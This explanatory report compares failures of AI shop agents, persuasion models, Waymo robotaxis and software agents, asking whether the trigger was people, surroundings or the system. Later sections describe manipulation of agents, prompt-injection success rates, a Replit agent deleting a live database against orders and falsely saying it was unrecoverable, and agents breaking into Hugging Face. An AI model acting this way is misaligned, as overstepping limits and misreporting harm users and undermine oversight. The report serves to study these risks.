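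By the end of that phase, the business rarely had a losing week. Claudius had become reliable with customers who dealt in good faith, but others could still trick it. One customer claimed without evidence that many colleagues had voted for a certain name for the chief executive, and Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job himself. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee mentioned an obscure 1958 law that forbids such contracts. They made this mistake without being deceived, because neither had looked up the law.

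The two phases suggest that ordinary business mistakes were easier to fix than gullibility, but the models, tools and instructions all changed together, which makes the comparison less reliable. The customers' behavior also changed. According to Anthropic, staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts and had moved on to other tricks, which accounted for some of the improvement in profits.

### Customers who want the shop to fail

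Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the setups from both phases in their newsroom. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that they persuaded the agent to give away its snacks and even a PlayStation 5. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says the machine went bankrupt after reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock.

This comparison comes closest to an experiment that changes only the customers. Much the same system that had begun to make money among Anthropic's staff went bankrupt when reporters set out to break it. The reporters had been invited to find weaknesses, though, and had nothing to lose if the business closed. Ordinary shoppers have less time for this and could get into trouble for fraud, so the newsroom result is best read as showing how bad things can get.

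### Shops that are open to the public

Andon Labs has since opened businesses that serve the general public. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent directs other agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages, while human staff do the physical work. The lead agent advertises jobs, interviews applicants by phone and hires them.

In April 2026, an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, received $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Slashdot, citing an SFGate article, reports that by September the money was down to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. The journalist, who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon, found no other customers and stock that resembled a museum gift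 shop's. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he was almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist.

The café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm the same month, run by a Gemini agent called Mona, has done no better. By mid-May it had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Mona obtained a permit for outdoor tables and opened accounts with wholesalers, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and forgot to order bread on some days. Andon Labs blames Mona's limited memory, since the agent loses track of orders once they drop out of the text it can consider at once. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to the lab's account quoted in Willison (2026).

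In November, the Stockholm café run by the AI Mona was still making no profit. On most days it had fewer than ten purchases, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*).

The agents caused these losses by buying the wrong things, forgetting what they had bought and attracting too few people. As far as the reports show, customers did not trick either business into them. One employee did cause trouble. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna had let the lateness continue after forgetting the attendance policy it had written.

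Nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager, so these results don't show how much worse the agents are than people. At ten sales a day and perhaps $8 a sale, the café would take in $80, which wouldn't pay one barista for a full shift, so no ordering system could make it profitable. A good manager might have brought in more customers or closed the café in June.

The simulation and the real shops also differ in much more than their customers. Real businesses have wages, deliveries, permits and a location, and the agents ran on different models. Andon Labs' summary of its earlier shops fits both explanations. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none had made a meaningful profit, because the agents planned badly over long periods and regularly put pleasing customers ahead of making money.

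### When the machine does the persuading

Customers persuaded Claudius to give up its stock, but language models are themselves very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it for a median of 14 minutes and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or a machine. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

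| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for their research and could win a £1,000 prize. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap between them and the AI only slightly, and no individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

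The models also did better when money was involved. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from the volume of what they write, not from reading people better. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters, some of the world's best, disappeared. Across the groups, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

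The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text. A trusted friend or an experienced salesperson, talking face to face, might be more persuasive than the debaters.

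Persuasion is also unusual because an agent can do harm by succeeding at its task, when it persuades people of something false, so greater skill can increase the safety risk. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

### Where an opponent gets to choose the weak point

The AIs that ran shops and the AIs that tried to persuade people were the same kind of program, and both dealt with people by text. They differed in how much one person could affect their results. When someone resists an AI's argument, the AI fails in only that conversation. Its score is an average over thousands of people, most of whom have no reason to outwit it, so it can do well with a general approach, without knowing what any particular person will say next.

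A shop that gives in to one customer can lose everything it has earned from the others. At a profit of 90 cents per snack, a $500 games console costs it the profit from about 556 sales. An agent's average performance hardly matters when people can keep trying until it fails. If it gives in to 1 attempt in 100, and a newsroom makes 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. The reporters can then tell one another what worked.

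Traders search for weaknesses at least as hard as reporters do, and they have more at stake. But they can search only by placing orders, and a well-run firm limits how much its program can lose. Prompt injection worked in the negotiating competition because an opponent's messages could contain commands as well as offers. Walmart's suppliers could not exploit its chatbot this way because it could agree only to terms the company had already approved.

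A shop could get some of this protection from payment software that blocks any sale below cost, whatever the agent has promised. That would have kept the PlayStation in the newsroom's machine, but it would not have fixed the Stockholm café's surplus of gloves or its shortage of customers.

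## What incident reports say about the source of harm

Regulators, city agencies and Waymo have described some failures of Waymo's taxis, including many that caused no crash, in enough detail to suggest what triggered each one. The trigger might be an unpredictable person, unusual surroundings such as a flood, or, when nothing else was unusual, the behavior of the system itself, which includes Waymo's remote staff.

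### A child in the road

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a schoolgirl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said she "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV, School Bus Fleet reports. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, preliminarily found that the car was travelling at 17 miles per hour when it braked and struck her, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. The girl fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

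If Waymo's account is right, this is a clear case of an unpredictable person, though nothing suggests that the girl was adapting to the car. Her exact movement was hard to foresee, but children are to be expected near a school, so part of the question is whether 17 miles per hour was slow enough for that street.

### Stopped school buses

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus picking up children in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for it. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus, and the Waymo car sent its remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth car had passed, an assistant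 in Michigan wrongly answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

The bus was making an ordinary stop and the rule is simple, so this failure came from the system's own conduct. The car sent its operator the right question, but the operator answered incorrectly.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars because they might slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it. It said it had finished updating their software by mid-November. A year later, NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the school bus violations came after it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly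 and then drove on while a student was crossing.

New software in the car can't by itself stop a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer, though NHTSA has yet to determine how many of the later violations resulted from wrong answers. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited.

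### Floodwater and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio. It detected the water but drove on at a lower speed, and the flood carried it into Salado Creek (Navarro and Clayton, 2026, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*). According to the recall documents, a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" when it detects water that it might not be able to cross (quoted in ABC7 News, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*).

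Nobody else's behaviour contributed to this. The depth of the water was hidden, and the car took the risk of driving in. Waymo temporarily suspended its service in the city. According to Transport Topics, the company's first remedy was to limit its cars' access to faster roads where flash floods might occur.

Closed freeway lanes, the main reason for California's freeway ban, have been a more persistent problem. In the incidents that led to the June recall, cars drove past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The documents for a second recall, in November, list eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). This second recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's cars, and at the end of November the company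 was still working on a permanent fix. After both the flood and the lane closures, Waymo first kept its cars off the difficult roads because it could not yet rely on the cars to handle them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights give driving a structure by showing who goes first, so drivers don't have to work out one another's intentions. When the lights failed, drivers had to work out who went first among themselves, and police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions. Both causes therefore acted together, because the power cut made the surroundings unusual and the people harder to predict.

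Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car first sent remote staff a request to confirm that its choice was safe. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited.

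A modest shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute but 30 arrive. The queue grows by ten a minute, so after an hour 600 requests are waiting and a new one will take half an hour to reach the front. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, speculates that poor handling of the queue may have made Waymo's delays worse than a shortage of staff alone would have. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* also notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so part of the trouble was between Waymo's own machines.

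The jams also affected people who weren't using the taxis. According to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve stranded cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that city staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

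*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo can now send instructions to its whole fleet during an outage, so cars don't have to send a query about each dark traffic light. This changes a precautionary procedure that Waymo adopted when it had fewer cars. It doesn't improve the cars' forecasts of other drivers, which suggests that Waymo sees its own procedure as a large part of the problem.

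### Ambulances and hand signals

Early on 1 March 2026, a mass shooting in Austin left four people dead, including the gunman, and injured 15. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route, The Austin Chronicle reports. The car had been trying to make a U-turn and was sideways across the road. A police officer got in and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026).

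A mass shooting is unusual and the street was chaotic, so people and surroundings both contributed. But the ambulance was easy to predict, because its driver plainly wanted to get through.

In July 2026, NHTSA announced that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, including cars that drove into active emergency scenes. In a letter to developers, the head of NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules the state had already introduced in response. Emergency officials can mark an area as closed, which gives a company two minutes to order its cars out. Companies must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds.

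In a different kind of incident, a Waymo car was following a police officer's signals at a junction when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo issued a recall and finished the software update on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is "a social behavior" as well as a matter of rules, and that this was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis. The collision only partly supports his argument. The officer apparently did nothing erratic, and the car obeyed the signals while it could see them. The problem was hidden information as well as social behavior, because the car then had to act without seeing the person whose instructions it was following.

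### Agents that outsiders misled

Nobody in these road incidents was trying to make the car fail, but some people do try to make software agents fail, as the reporters did when they emptied the newsroom's vending machine.

The most serious well-documented case dates from September 2025. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had misled Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by claiming to work for a legitimate security company. The agent then helped the group attack about 30 organisations, and a small number of the attacks succeeded.

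Controlled tests can measure how often attacks succeed, which individual cases can't. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their operators' rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. For most of the forbidden actions, though, nearly all the agents broke the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

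In August 2025, Anthropic published test results for an agent that operates a web browser. Malicious instructions planted in emails, web pages and documents succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one test, the agent deleted a user's emails without asking. That November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, though in a different test. These figures come from deliberate attacks on 2025 models, so they don't show how often an ordinary message misleads an agent today.

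### Agents that nobody misled

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a technology investor who was trying it out, even though he had told it to make no changes. It also wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. Replit responded by separating the databases its agents use for development from live ones.

The main counterexample to the idea that harm comes from unpredictable people is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August 2026 investigation traced the break-in to the agents' own conduct, with no unpredictable human involved.

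### What case reports cannot show

Incident reports don't show how many hours passed without incident. Schools in Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations by Waymo's cars, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. The rate would be one in 100 if they met 2,500 buses, but one in 10,000 if they met 250,000. Human drivers are also a poor standard here, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January weren't Waymo's. The NTSB was examining robotaxis, so its report names only one of the six.

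The power cut comes closest to having such a count, but its numbers are hard to combine. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang, while SFCTA refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Stoppages and stalled cars are different counts, because one car can stop several times. A car that stopped for two minutes might also have crossed the junction afterwards and be counted among the 7,000 successes. Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many cars there were for each remote worker.

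Striking cases also attract far more reports than dull ones. The AI Incident Database, which collects press coverage of harm involving AI, lists several articles about the ambulance in Austin, but a taxi that blocks a delivery van for ten minutes is unlikely to get any. Austin's own count is broader, with 172 incidents since July 2024, about a third of which the city classed as safety issues. But according to Axios, it includes only incidents that people or city departments reported.

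Recalls are biased in a different way, because companies issue them to correct faults. An accident that starts when a child runs into the road may not involve a fault in the car, so it may appear only in the crash statistics. A car that mishandles floodwater, however, leads to a recall. A list of recalls would therefore make surroundings and software look like the main causes of harm even if unpredictable people caused most of it.

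Most incidents also have several causes, and which one is classified as the trigger depends partly on who is classifying. For example, someone who considered the remote assistant in Michigan an unpredictable person would classify the school-bus case differently. Better data could fix some of these problems. California's new rules require companies to report how often their cars get stuck or brake hard, along with the miles they drive.

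### How often and how badly

| Incident | What set it off | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|
| Child in Santa Monica | A person | Minor injuries |
| Flooded road | Surroundings | An empty taxi swept away |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Surroundings | None |
| School bus, 12 January | The system, including its remote staff | None |
| Officer hidden from view | A person and surroundings | A collision |
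| Power cut | All three | An ambulance delayed by 40 minutes and firefighters blocked |
| Shooting in Austin | People and surroundings | An ambulance diverted |
| Espionage campaign | Outsiders who misled the agent | Break-ins at a few organisations |
| Deleted database | The system | Live data deleted |
| Hugging Face | The system | A break-in at another company |

Ten hand-picked cases can't show which trigger is most common. For self-driving cars, the crash record is a better guide to frequency. Nearly all of Waymo's remaining injury crashes involve other people, though those people didn't necessarily behave unpredictably.

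For software agents, there is better evidence that other people affect how often harm occurs when those people intend harm and can keep trying. A shopper who changes her mind at random is also unpredictable, but she isn't searching for a message that will make the agent cause harm.

The severity of the harm doesn't clearly depend on what triggered the incident. The car in the flood happened to be empty, but a passenger could have drowned. Children boarding a bus are in danger from a passing car because they are exposed to it, even if they all behave predictably. Severity also depends on how many machines fail together. A child who runs into the road affects one car, whereas the power cut affected cars across the city, and a software fault can affect the whole fleet.

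An attacker can make the harm worse by choosing a valuable target, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face reached one without an attacker's help. Whatever the cause, the damage an agent can do depends on what it has access to. Replit's separation of its databases would have protected Lemkin's data from both a malicious outsider's instructions and the agent's own mistake.
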